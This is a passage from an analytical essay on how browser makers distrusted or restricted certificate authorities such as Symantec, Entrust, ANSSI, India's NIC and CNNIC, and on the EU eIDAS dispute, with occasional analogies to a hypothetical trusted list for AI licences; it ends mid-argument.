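A CA that discovers between audits that it has broken a rule publishes an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker. For example, Entrust (2024) reported that it had issued 6,008 certificates over four days while the policy document linked to them contained a typographical error. The certificates were as Entrust intended, but they still counted as improperly issued. Mozilla counted 136 open incidents at many different CAs between 1 January and 20 May 2024, so a browser maker that removed a CA for one mistake would soon have few CAs left.

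If the incidents form a pattern, the browser maker can ask the CA for an explanation and a plan. Mozilla discusses the CA's answers on a public mailing list, where anyone can comment, and then makes its own decision. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google judges a CA by whether its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it, a question on which two careful reviewers could disagree.

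### Symantec and the 30,000 certificates

Symantec, an American security company, owned several of the oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte. In 2015 it disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, which included Google and Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google had found several more in public certificate logs with "a few minutes of work". From 1 June 2016 Symantec had to enter all its new certificates in these logs.

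In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla mailing list reported more suspicious certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces them to CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that could check customers and issue certificates in Symantec's name. An investigation confirmed 127 improper certificates. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also kept incomplete records of its telephone checks, so nobody could confirm that it had made them properly.

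Google's March 2017 proposal claimed that the number of misissued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Markham (2017) forwarded the proposal to Mozilla's mailing list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Symantec replied that the true number was "127 certificates – not 30,000", that these certificates had harmed no consumers, and that Google had singled it out although several certificate authorities were involved. The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reprints the reply.

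The two companies were counting different things. Symantec counted certificates with a confirmed fault. Google's figure roughly matches the total number of certificates that Symantec had promised to review (more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the other partners). Google had not shown that all of these were improper, and Tune The Web's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* fairly criticises Google for leaving out the word "potentially". But Symantec could not show that only 127 were improper, because it was judging the other partners' certificates from the partners' own logs, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable.

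Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its partners. It explained that CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the clean audit for the year to June 2016 could not have caught them. Mozilla found that CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money without Symantec noticing. It also found that another partner had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements, and that a third partner's auditors had reported that poorly trained staff were issuing certificates. Mozilla conceded that it had not objected either when Symantec's own audit reports listed serious faults. A list keeper for AI licences would need staff to read the audit reports it collected.

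Symantec had also signed a certificate for the US government's certificate system, which had applied for Mozilla's trust but seemed unlikely ever to meet Mozilla's conditions. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made Firefox accept every certificate the system issued. Symantec blamed browsers for ignoring limits written into the certificates, and let its certificate expire instead of revoking it. Another CA, IdenTrust, had also signed a certificate for the system but revoked it about a week after Mozilla raised the problem.

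### Why Symantec could not be removed overnight

In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made, though Google cautioned that this figure gave more weight to busy sites. If browsers had rejected all Symantec certificates in one day, users would have seen warnings across a large part of the web.

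Google thought so many warnings would teach people to ignore them, which would help real attackers later. Some website owners also had few alternatives, because their customers' older devices recognised only certain long-established CAs, and Symantec owned several of these. If only one browser acted, users would probably blame the browser.

Google first proposed to limit the lifetime of Symantec's certificates in steps, from 33 months down to nine. In July 2017, after months of discussion, it settled on a schedule based on the date of issue. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records the steps:

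| When Symantec's old systems issued the certificate | First version of Chrome to reject it |
|---|---|
| Before 1 June 2016 | Chrome 66 (April 2018) |
| From 1 June 2016 to 1 December 2017 | Chrome 70 (October 2018) |
| After 1 December 2017 | Chrome 65 |

The oldest certificates were the riskiest because Symantec had not been required to log all of them, so outsiders could not search the unlogged ones for bad certificates. Google avoided releases around the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. It also introduced the last step to a small share of Chrome 70 users, then to the rest over several weeks, so that the owner of a neglected site would hear from some users before the change reached all of them.

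Mozilla had wanted to reject the oldest certificates in December 2017. On its mailing list, Alex Gaynor argued that any organisation unable to replace a certificate in four months had more serious problems, and that CAs should not benefit from delaying the process. David Ross pointed out that removing DigiNotar had not caused a disaster. DigiNotar was far smaller, so that comparison is weak, but Gaynor had a good point, since Chrome kept accepting certificates from before June 2016 for 15 months after the problem became public. J.C. Jones replied that Firefox would achieve little by moving first, because Chrome's many users would remain exposed and Firefox's would wonder why some sites worked only in Chrome. Mozilla eventually scheduled its own change for May 2018.

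Google's plan let Symantec stay in business while it rebuilt its systems and an independent CA issued certificates on its behalf. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec chose DigiCert for this role, then decided to sell DigiCert the whole business instead of rebuilding. The sale closed on 31 October 2017, a month before browsers stopped accepting new certificates from the old systems. DigiCert promised to replace the affected certificates for free.

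In 2017 Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. The sale gave customers a successor in time, but it also meant that a CA could lose its standing and still be paid well for its customers. Countries cannot sell their AI regulators, so to remove one that had licensed a large share of the world's training runs, they would have to arrange for another to take over its cases, preferably before announcing the removal.

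### Entrust's broken promises

Entrust's troubles in 2024 began when an outsider's alert led it to discover that it had left a required web link to its policy out of about 26,668 certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The newsletter Feisty Duck described the incidents as mostly small technical problems that automated checks before issuance could have prevented. Mozilla also considered them relatively minor at first, but Entrust deliberately kept issuing faulty certificates for a while and was slow to revoke them.

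Entrust's chief executive admitted most of this in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). He wrote that Entrust had allowed its customers extra time, although the rules gave a CA five days to revoke such certificates. He acknowledged that Entrust might have prevented the incidents by fully carrying out its earlier promises. He also announced that Entrust had moved its certificate compliance team into a larger department and set up two boards to review changes.

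Mozilla had asked Entrust to explain the causes of its incidents, compare its conduct with the promises it made after similar incidents in 2020, and propose a way to restore confidence. Mozilla rejected Entrust's response. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that the new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from those Entrust had already broken. Wilson wanted Entrust to explain its failures candidly and make commitments that outsiders could measure. Google had already announced its own decision on 27 June 2024, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises.

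A CA that gives its customers extra time to replace certificates after a harmless fault might do the same after a dangerous one, and browser makers have to rely on its promises in both cases. That is a reason to remove a CA even over missing links and typographical errors, which do not help anyone to impersonate a website. Removal may still seem harsh, and replacing thousands of certificates in five days is expensive for customers.

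Google first set 31 October as the last day for new Entrust certificates, then moved it to 11 November to match the release of Chrome 131. Mozilla chose 30 November. Mike Shaver, a participant on the mailing list, asked why the dates differed, since a website owner who tested a certificate in one browser might wrongly assume that it worked in the other.

Entrust then arranged to vet organisations applying for certificates from another CA, SSL.com. CrossCert had done similar work for Symantec, but SSL.com kept control of domain checks, issuance and revocation, so Mozilla supported the arrangement. If a country's AI regulator lost its standing, its staff could similarly prepare the files while another country's regulator inspected the developers and signed the licences.

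*Restoring Trust* (Wilkinson, 2024) set out Entrust's aim of returning to Chrome's list. In January 2025, however, Sectigo, another CA, acquired Entrust's certificate business (France, 2025, *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*).

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year, compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress.

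The announcement does not list any incidents or distinguish between the two companies, and much of its wording comes from the Entrust announcement. Anyone who wants to know what Netlock did wrong has to search the public incident reports and guess which ones mattered to Google.

### How a cut-off date works

Chrome and Firefox used cut-off dates for Entrust, and Chrome used one for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Certificates issued before the cut-off date stay valid until they expire, which at the time took at most 398 days. The browser maker could therefore delete the CA from its list about 13 months after the cut-off without breaking any sites.

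The browser cannot rely on a certificate's start date, because the CA writes it and can backdate it. Mozilla found that Symantec had backdated a certificate around the end of 2013. The rules allowed backdating unless it was meant to get around a technical control, as it would be if a CA backdated certificates to avoid a cut-off date.

Chrome therefore uses the public logs. A CA submits each certificate to the logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which the browser can check. Chrome compares the earliest timestamp with the cut-off. Here is how it would treat three imaginary certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, each valid for 398 days, given the cut-off at the end of 31 July 2025 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

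| Certificate | Start date written by the CA | Earliest log timestamp (UTC) | Result in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 June 2025 | 10 June, 09:00 | Accepted until it expires in July 2026 |
| B | 31 July 2025 | 31 July, 23:00 | Accepted until it expires in September 2026 |
| C | 30 July 2025 | 1 August, 09:00 | Rejected |

Certificate B just makes the deadline, although it is already 1 August in Taiwan. The CA issued certificate C a day late but backdated it, so a browser that relied on the date written in the certificate would accept it.

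Firefox did rely on the start date written in each certificate when it removed Entrust. Ayer (2024) argued in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that this provided almost no security. Mozilla threatened to reject completely any CA it caught backdating certificates, but Firefox did not yet require CAs to log their certificates, so a dishonest CA could leave the backdated ones out of the logs. Ayer proposed rejecting every Entrust certificate that expired after 2 January 2026, which was 398 days after Mozilla's cut-off. Entrust could then have gained nothing by backdating, because a false start date would not have kept a certificate valid past that day.

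Chrome's method depends on log operators being honest. Because Chrome uses the earliest timestamp, one operator backdating entries could be enough to get a late certificate accepted. The CA should therefore not control the logs, but Symantec ran some of its own.

Cut-offs can also fail in programs other than browsers. Many of these programs copy Mozilla's list of CAs, usually in a file format with no standard place for a cut-off date. Ayer found that most of them would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject all Entrust certificates, including the old ones that Mozilla meant to keep accepting.

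Countries could use the same method for AI licences. They would need a public register, run by somebody other than the regulator, that recorded each licence on the day the regulator issued it. A training run licensed before the cut-off could then finish, which would be reasonable if the regulator's fault was late paperwork. But if the regulator had been skipping safety inspections, the older licences would be as doubtful as the new ones, and a cut-off would let those runs continue. Ayer made a similar point about CAs, describing a cut-off as a way to retire one that has fallen short but is not immediately dangerous.

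### Size, conflicts of interest and appeals

During the Symantec discussion, one participant accused the company of still playing "too big to fail". Chrome's timetables give the complaint some support:

| CA | Google announced its plan | Last day for new certificates in Chrome | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 27 July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Rejected in two stages, by October 2018 |
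| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Accepted until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Accepted until they expired |

Symantec and Entrust had more than four months to stop issuing, and the other two had only two. Symantec had also had six months of discussion before Google settled its plan. But Symantec's customers were treated worst, because they had to replace certificates that had not expired. Part of the difference is technical, since the feature that applies cut-offs by log timestamp was still recent in 2024, according to Google.

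Google's test favours large CAs. A CA with millions of customers is almost by definition valuable to Chrome's users, so it can present more risk before that risk outweighs its value. Google can reasonably defend this because removing a large CA harms more people.

Google also had an interest in the Symantec case. Symantec had issued test certificates in Google's name, and Google ran a CA of its own under one of Symantec's roots. Google exempted a few such CAs from the removal on the grounds that they were audited and not operated by Symantec. By April 2017 Google and Apple were the only companies left in Symantec's programme for these CAs, so the exemption almost certainly covered Google's own. There was a case for the exemption, since Mozilla's complaints about poor audits in that programme concerned other companies, mainly Aetna and UniCredit. Mozilla also investigated Symantec separately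 and settled on a final date within a week of Google's, so Google's interests probably did not decide the outcome. Still, someone other than Google should have approved the exemption.

None of these CAs could appeal to an outside body, but they did get an informal hearing. Symantec answered Mozilla's allegations one by one, and Mozilla struck out several for lack of evidence, including a claim that one customer could control another's certificates. Google asked for public comments on its March proposal and changed it substantially. It then skipped the approval step that normally ends that process and treated the matter as a product decision.

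This is better than DigiNotar's treatment, and was possible because nobody was known to be using the certificates to attack users. But the people who heard Symantec's answers were also its accusers. There were months between the announcement and the cut-off, so an outside panel could have reviewed each decision before it took effect.

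## Browser action against government-linked issuers

Governments run CAs too, and browser makers have acted against several of them. After French and Indian bodies issued false certificates in 2013 and 2014, Google accepted their roots only for a list of domestic addresses. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from China's CNNIC. Browser makers later blocked a root that Kazakhstan's government was using to read its citizens' traffic. Russia set up its own root in response to a shortage of foreign certificates.

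### The French treasury's certificate

On 3 December 2013 Google learned of false certificates for several of its domains, according to its *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013). The false certificates depended on the root certificate of ANSSI, the French government's cyber-security agency, which certified government websites. The finance ministry's treasury department could issue certificates under that root. It created an intermediate certificate, which lets its holder issue certificates for any website, and installed it in a device that inspected traffic on its internal network.

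When somebody on the network opened a Google page, the device made a Google certificate, decrypted the traffic, inspected it and passed it on. Companies can do this themselves by creating a root and installing it on their employees' computers, as a Mozilla manager noted in a comment on Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013). The treasury didn't need to install a root for its device, because browsers everywhere already accepted ANSSI's. Anyone who stole the device's key could therefore have impersonated any website to people outside the ministry.

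ANSSI blamed "human error" during work to strengthen the ministry's security and said the mistake had done no harm, in a statement quoted in Softpedia's *French Certificate Authority ANSSI Detects Erroneously Issued Certificates*. Mozilla later said the department had decided to intercept traffic to block websites it considered unsafe, and Google reported that people on the network knew their traffic was being inspected. Both ANSSI's and Mozilla's accounts may be partly true, if someone set up the interception on purpose but chose the wrong kind of certificate by mistake.

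ANSSI revoked the intermediate certificate, but some people wanted its root removed too. According to a request on Mozilla's bug tracker, ANSSI's latest audit on file dated from 2011, and ANSSI had apparently done it itself. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla told a reader that removing a root is "destructive enough that you don't want to make a mistake". On 12 December Google announced that it would limit the root to .fr and the domains of twelve French overseas territories. Mozilla's *Hard code ANSSI(DCISS) to french gov dns space* records that Mozilla had planned to allow only gouv.fr. ANSSI asked for Google's longer list because French courts, universities and the parliament use other addresses, and Mozilla agreed.

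### How a scope limit works

An internet certificate can contain a field called name constraints, which lists the domains that its holder may certify. ANSSI's root certificate had no such list, and Mozilla could not add one because ANSSI had signed the certificate. Mozilla's developers therefore programmed Firefox to treat ANSSI's root as if it contained the limit.

The software rejects a website's certificate unless every name in it is a permitted ending or ends in a dot followed by one. If the dot were not required, fakegov.in would count as part of gov.in.

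The test depends only on the site's name, so users in Paris and Lima are equally safe from a false ANSSI certificate when they visit google.com. Neither is safe at google.fr, because ANSSI can still certify any .fr address, including those of private companies and newspapers.

Scope limits suit a government CA because it mostly serves its own country's public sites, which it can still certify, and has little need to certify foreign ones. Removing the root would have put warnings on French public services for a fault unrelated to them.

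The limit can still block sites it should allow, and a CA can sometimes evade it. A user reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that Firefox had begun to reject a school site in Caen, although its address ended in .fr. A CA can escape its limit if another accepted CA certifies its key, because the browser can then build a chain that avoids the limited root. According to another entry on the tracker, the US government was willing to have its certificate system limited to .gov and .mil, but another CA had certified that system. The developer who raised the problem suggested looking up the limit by the CA's public key, so that it would apply whichever chain the browser used. A list keeper for AI licences would need the same rule, or country B's regulator could get round a limit by obtaining a second certificate from a friendly neighbour.

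Limiting the domains a CA may issue certificates for need not be a punishment. Turkey's government CA asked for such a limit when it applied to Mozilla, naming nine domain endings such as gov.tr and edu.tr. In its draft proposal *CA:NameConstraints*, Mozilla considered giving every root a list of permitted top-level domains. Over the previous year, 60% of roots had issued certificates for ten or fewer top-level domains, and 28% had never issued one for .com. Limits for everyone would have been a small burden for most CAs and spared governments the embarrassment of being singled out. Mozilla also planned to begin with a test mode that would count violations without rejecting the certificates, and this might have caught the problem in Caen.

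### India's subordinate body

On 2 July 2014 Google found more false certificates for its domains. They came from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body that India's Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA) had authorised to issue certificates. As Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) explains, Windows trusted the CCA's root certificate, so Internet Explorer and Chrome on Windows did too. Firefox had never included that root. The CCA revoked NIC's intermediate certificates on 3 July.

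On 8 July the CCA reported that NIC's process for issuing certificates had been compromised and that only four certificates were false, three for Google and one for Yahoo. Google already knew of others and concluded that the extent of the breach was unknown. *In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC* (Wilson, 2014) notes that Microsoft listed 45 domain names at risk, 18 of them Google's and 27 Yahoo's.

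DigiNotar had also been unable to count its false certificates, and browser makers had removed it completely. This time Google limited the CCA's root to seven domains, including gov.in, the central bank's rbi.org.in and bankofindia.co.in. Chrome would reject any false certificate for Google or Yahoo under that root, even if nobody had found it. The limit was tighter than the French one, since it left out google.co.in and most other Indian addresses. It did not protect the seven domains themselves. Chrome had blocked NIC's intermediate certificates, but if the intruder had also got into another of the CCA's subordinate bodies, Chrome could still have accepted a false certificate for the Bank of India's site.

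The Indian minister for communications told parliament in August that the intruders had apparently broken in from outside India. According to his written answer, in Lok Sabha's *Digital Certificates* (2014), NIC had been told to overhaul its technical, physical and procedural security, and other Indian CAs had been advised on strengthening theirs. The answer does not give the number of false certificates. The limit did not affect the CCA's legal position in India, where every electronic signature under the Information Technology Act depends on its root, according to the Controller of Certifying Authorities' *Root CA FAQ*. But India could not make an American browser accept NIC's certificates after reinstating NIC under its own law. A reader of Google's post later complained that Chrome was still rejecting them although the CCA had lifted its suspension of NIC.

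Such a limit would protect other countries less well under an AI agreement, because a dangerous model, unlike a false certificate for an Indian bank, can do harm anywhere. Members could still refuse B's licences in their own data centres while B's operators kept accepting them. That would deny B's developers foreign chips but would not make a model trained on B's own chips any safer.

### China's CNNIC and the Egyptian firm

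CNNIC is a non-profit organisation, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, that sold certificates to the general public. In March 2015 it gave an intermediate certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company that wanted to become a certificate authority under CNNIC's root. The certificate was for testing and lasted 23 days, but it had no limit on the websites it could cover. Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) reports MCS's explanation that CNNIC had given it no guidance on storing the key, so it had used what it thought was its most secure system. That system was a firewall able to intercept encrypted traffic, and when somebody on MCS's network went online, it automatically generated certificates for Google's domains.

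CNNIC's contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains that MCS owned. But CNNIC had not checked where MCS would keep the key, and MCS had no written policy. CNNIC's published practices did not provide for giving outsiders such a certificate. CNNIC told Mozilla that the certificate was only a test and that it had planned to update its documents at its next audit, in April.

Langley (2015), in *Maintaining digital certificate security*, first announced that Google had blocked MCS's certificate. On 1 April, after Google and CNNIC had investigated together, he added that Google's products would stop recognising both of CNNIC's roots. Chrome would still accept CNNIC's existing certificates for a limited time, using a published list. Google and CNNIC believed that nobody had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network. Google invited CNNIC to apply again once it had better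 controls and had entered all its certificates in public logs.

Mozilla instead announced that Firefox would reject any CNNIC certificate with a start date of 1 April 2015 or later. To get the restriction lifted, CNNIC would have to go through Mozilla's whole application process again. To guard against backdating, Mozilla asked CNNIC for a complete list of its valid certificates and said it would publish the list. If someone found a certificate with an earlier start date that was not on the list, Mozilla could take further action. Firefox later included a Mozilla list of the older certificates and accepted only those on it, which made backdating pointless. This method would suit AI licences well, since a regulator will have issued far fewer licences than a CA has certificates.

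CNNIC (2015) had denied on 25 March that it had issued any certificate for intercepting traffic. Mozilla accepted this, as MCS had broken its contract. CNNIC also said it had withdrawn MCS's authorisation on 22 March, and it reserved the right to take legal action. After Google's decision, CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called the decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and promised customers that their rights would not suffer. Once Google's temporary list ran out, CNNIC could not keep that promise for customers whose visitors used Chrome.

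### Whether browser makers treated like cases alike

Mozilla compared CNNIC with three earlier CAs whose intermediate certificates had ended up in interception devices:

| CA | What happened | What Mozilla did |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, a commercial CA (2012) | Knowingly gave a company two intermediate certificates for interception | Blocked both and took no other action against Trustwave |
| TurkTrust, a commercial CA (2013) | Issued intermediate certificates by mistake, and one ended up in an interception device | Blocked them, and delayed TurkTrust's application for a new root by about five months for an extra audit |
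| ANSSI (2013) | A subordinate body created one for interception, against the rules | Blocked it and limited the root to French domains |
| CNNIC (2015) | Deliberately gave one to an outside firm it had not vetted, which used it for interception against its contract | Blocked it and rejected all new certificates from CNNIC |

Trustwave received the lightest treatment even though its intentions were the worst. Mozilla can fairly defend this because it changed its rules in response to the Trustwave case. In February 2012 it warned every CA that it might remove the CA's root if anyone used a subordinate's certificate for interception after 27 April. CNNIC replied that it had never given such a certificate to a third party, and in May 2014 it confirmed that it operated all three of its subordinate CAs itself.

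ANSSI is a closer comparison, since it broke the rules after the same warning. Langley noticed the similarity before Google had decided how to respond to CNNIC. Mozilla thought CNNIC's conduct was worse, because CNNIC had passed the certificate to a separate organisation and had broken its own published practices. But limiting CNNIC to Chinese domains would have stopped false certificates for google.com, as limiting ANSSI to French domains did, and Mozilla did not explain why it had not chosen this option. Perhaps the best reason is that browsers would still have had to trust CNNIC within those limits, and its written assurances had proved unreliable.

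Google's treatment of India and China is harder to reconcile. The Indian breach produced an unknown number of false certificates in the names of two companies with huge numbers of users, and the CCA miscounted them. CNNIC's error probably affected nobody outside a laboratory. If the remedy should depend on the danger to users, Google was too lenient with India. CNNIC was more to blame if the issuer's conduct is what matters, because it chose to hand over its authority, whereas an intruder attacked one of the CCA's subordinates.

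Some people thought the decision was political. Richard Wang, of the Chinese CA WoSign, wrote on a CA/Browser Forum mailing list that browsers should treat Western and Chinese CAs the same, and pointed out that Comodo and TurkTrust had kept their roots. A Google engineer referred him to Mozilla's account, and Wang (2015) replied that he had read it carefully and found it clear. A Chinese user told Mozilla that it should also stop accepting American issuers because of the US government's surveillance programmes. AFP's *China blasts Google security move as 'unacceptable'* (2015) described the dispute as the latest escalation of tensions involving Google.

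Opponents of the Chinese government also gave Google's decision a political meaning that Google had not claimed. *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*, by the campaign group GreatFire, treated Google's first announcement as proof that CNNIC had helped to intercept the traffic of Apple, Microsoft and Yahoo users in China. Google had found only that CNNIC had trusted an unfit company. GreatFire's *CNNIC censored Google and Mozilla’s posts about CNNIC CA* reports that a Chinese blogger who translated Google's post got a call from the propaganda department telling him to delete the translation. The call is evidence of how Chinese officials reacted, but it has no bearing on Google's reasons for the decision.

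Mozilla's earlier record counts against a political motive. It had admitted CNNIC under its ordinary procedure and kept it on the list for another five years, despite what Edge (2010), in *Mozilla and CNNIC*, called a "firestorm of protest". If Mozilla had wanted an excuse to exclude a Chinese government body, it could have used that protest. Still, its policy let it remove any CA at its sole discretion and for any reason, so CNNIC had no standard against which to contest the penalty. In Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates*, the security team wrote that it "could" apply the same response to any CA in the same situation, but did not promise to. Members of an AI agreement would need to write down which faults lead to which remedy before the first dispute, because any comparison between cases that they make afterwards will look like an excuse.

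### Who answers for a subordinate body

In all three cases someone below the root had misused the authority to issue certificates or lost control of it. Google held that a root CA is responsible for every certificate issued under it, and Mozilla had told all its CAs the same in 2012. Relying parties have good reason to insist on this, because they chose to accept the root and usually know nothing about the bodies under it. If ANSSI could disclaim responsibility for the treasury's certificates, a CA could avoid any rule by delegating the work.

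Even if an issuer is responsible for everything done under its authority, different failures may deserve different remedies. An issuer that vetted a subordinate, limited its powers and reported the problem promptly gives relying parties less reason to doubt the rest of its work. CNNIC had done almost none of this in advance. Mozilla's rules, in full effect since May 2014, required each intermediate certificate either to contain a technical limit or to be disclosed and audited. CNNIC thought that restricting MCS by contract was enough for a test. If it had written the same restriction into MCS's certificate, browsers would have rejected the Google certificates automatically.

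An audit alone would probably have missed the problem. The certificate was due to expire within 23 days, and the rules required a CA to check only one certificate or 3% of those it had issued each quarter, whichever was greater. An auditor could read every AI licence from a regulator that issues a few dozen a year.

Another weakness of the Indian arrangement was that the supervisor and the subordinate belonged to the same ministry. Wilson pointed out that the CCA also approved NIC's auditor, and that its guidelines for website certificates were two pages long. He argued that government CAs should meet the same standards as commercial ones or be limited to their own governments' domains. He wrote for the CA Security Council, an association of commercial CAs with an interest in keeping government rivals small, but his point about the auditor does not depend on that interest.

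Mozilla's *Add CCA India root certificate* shows that when India applied to join Firefox's list, staff decided to examine the CCA's seven subordinate CAs one at a time before considering the root, rather than rely on the CCA to vouch for them. Mozilla rejected NIC's application because of the breach and said any other body that applied would have to accept the Indian limit. The CCA eventually dropped the request because it had built a new hierarchy. In a later application to Mozilla, it described a separate chain for website certificates, which CAs had to issue from isolated, offline systems.

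Country B's regulator might likewise let a regional office sign licences. The other members could accept that if B had to name the office on the trusted list and write the office's limits into its certificate. They should hold B responsible for the office's mistakes, and B should not choose its auditor alone.

### Kazakhstan's interception root

Kazakhstan's government told people to install a government root certificate on their own devices, so the root did not need to be on the browsers' lists. Internet providers then used certificates under that root to intercept traffic to some foreign sites. Companies use the same method to inspect their employees' traffic. The government presented the plan as a security measure. It gave up its first attempt and later tried again with a new root. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked both roots.

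The browser makers had to override their users' settings, because browsers normally accept any root that a computer's owner has added, even if it is not on the browser's own list. A scope limit would not have helped, because the government was intercepting its own citizens' traffic. Overriding users' settings is easier to justify when people install a root because they would otherwise lose access to websites, and may not understand that it lets the government read their messages. The drawback was that anyone whose provider kept intercepting traffic would get an error instead of the page.

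### Russia's separate root

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, sanctions led foreign CAs to stop serving many Russian organisations, including large banks. Browsers would have shown warnings on these organisations' websites once their certificates expired or the CAs revoked them. Russia's digital ministry responded by creating a root CA and offering Russian organisations free certificates. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accept the root. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge do not, so their users get a warning on sites that use these certificates unless they install the root themselves.

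Russia could do this because customers of its banks and public services cannot easily go elsewhere, and because it already had a domestic browser to offer them. A foreign shop has no reason to use a certificate that most of its visitors' browsers reject. The separate root therefore keeps Russian sites working for people in Russia but gives Russia no influence over what browsers accept in other countries. It also makes people in Russia more vulnerable, because a browser that accepts the root for every site would accept a false certificate for a foreign e-mail service too, and no outside root programme could hold the ministry accountable for it.

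A country that lost its place on an AI trusted list could do the same if it had enough chips. Its regulator would keep issuing licences, its own data centres would accept them, and it could invite friendly countries to use its list. Two lists would be manageable if each covered different data centres, but in a country that recognised both, an operator could accept licences issued under either, and developers would apply to the less strict regulator. A country without chips would gain much less from its own list, because its developers would still need foreign data centres that refused its licences.

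## The dispute over whether browsers may reject EU-approved issuers

Chrome and Firefox never accepted Russia's root, and the Russian government could not make them. The European Union, by contrast, has required browser makers by law since 2024 to recognise one type of website certificate from issuers on the member states' trusted lists. A browser maker may block such a certificate because of a security breach, but the authority that supervises the issuer then investigates and can ask the browser maker to accept it again. Google, Mozilla and hundreds of researchers opposed these rules.

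### Certificates that name the owner of a website

An ordinary certificate may prove only that a site's owner controls its domain name. A qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC) also names the company or person behind the site. The EU created QWACs in 2014, in the first version of eIDAS, and only a qualified trust service provider can issue them.

Few websites wanted a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC). Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, studied the dispute through published documents and 15 interviews. They found that QWACs had spread mainly in financial services, because of EU payments law. Browsers once highlighted the owner's name when a website had a similar commercial certificate, in some cases with a green address bar, but all the major browsers had stopped doing so by 2020. Studies had suggested that the display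 did little for users, though others disputed those findings.

In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise QWACs and show the names in them. Niestadt (2023), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the aim was to get more websites to use QWACs. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed with the Commission, while the Parliament was still debating.

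The proposal affected security because a website normally uses one certificate both to identify its owner and to supply the public key that protects the encrypted connection. A browser that has to accept a QWAC as a site's only certificate therefore has to accept the QWAC's issuer for encryption too. Such an issuer can certify any website, so its mistakes could expose the customers of a bank that had never bought a QWAC.

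### The open letters and the replies

Security researchers objected in an open letter of March 2022, hosted by the digital-rights group EFF (2022). They blamed the low uptake of QWACs on technical design flaws. Bennett explained Mozilla's worry with an example in which Hungary, France, Finland and Cyprus each chose their own CAs and every browser had to accept them all, even if its maker thought them untrustworthy.

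The dispute grew in late 2023, after a draft leaked from the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Mozilla (2023) published a letter from ten companies warning that browsers might have to accept CAs they had rejected or removed for repeated failures. Browser makers also could not set their own conditions, such as entry in the public certificate logs, unless the standards body ETSI adopted them. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) warned that Article 45 could hold back web security for decades.

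A separate letter organised by scientists had 504 signatories from 39 countries by 8 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). The signatories asked lawmakers to make clear that Article 45 would not interfere with decisions about which keys and certificates secure web traffic, The Record reported. Mozilla also warned that any member state could use the rule to intercept the traffic of people throughout the EU. Supporters of the rule called this absurd, because the state would have to corrupt a provider and get past its auditors and supervisor, and would run a high risk of detection. That risk depends partly on browsers insisting on public logs, one of the conditions in dispute.

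European Signature Dialog, which represents leading European providers, replied for the CAs in *ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023). It complained that browser makers both compete with its members and regulate them, and that nobody can appeal their decisions. It cited browser makers' plan to cut the maximum life of certificates from 13 months to 90 days despite what it called widespread opposition. It also argued that qualified providers already followed the browsers' rules as well as stricter EU ones.

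European Signature Dialog's reply supported its critics on two points. The organisation rejected the claim that browser makers could not add conditions, but then explained that they could propose new ones to ETSI. It also denied that one national authority could make browsers restore a CA, but then defended that procedure as fair.

Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a Mozilla campaign, argued that these statements contradicted what journalists had heard at a question-and-answer session on 9 November. It also complained that the Commission had dismissed the security concerns as unfounded without naming the experts who had advised it. The campaign pointed out that the group's members sell QWACs. Browser makers also have interests of their own, and Google runs a CA.

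### The two arguments

The argument for the EU's rule runs roughly as follows:

1. A CA that the main browsers reject can hardly sell certificates to websites, so choosing CAs is a form of regulation.
2. The companies that choose are mostly American, some of them compete with the CAs they judge, and a rejected CA has no outside body to appeal to.
3. Elected governments, rather than foreign companies, should make decisions with this much effect on Europeans.
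4. The EU already has laws, auditors and supervisors for this purpose.
5. Browsers should therefore accept the issuers that the EU approves, and take any complaints to the supervisors.

The browser makers and researchers argued from different premises:

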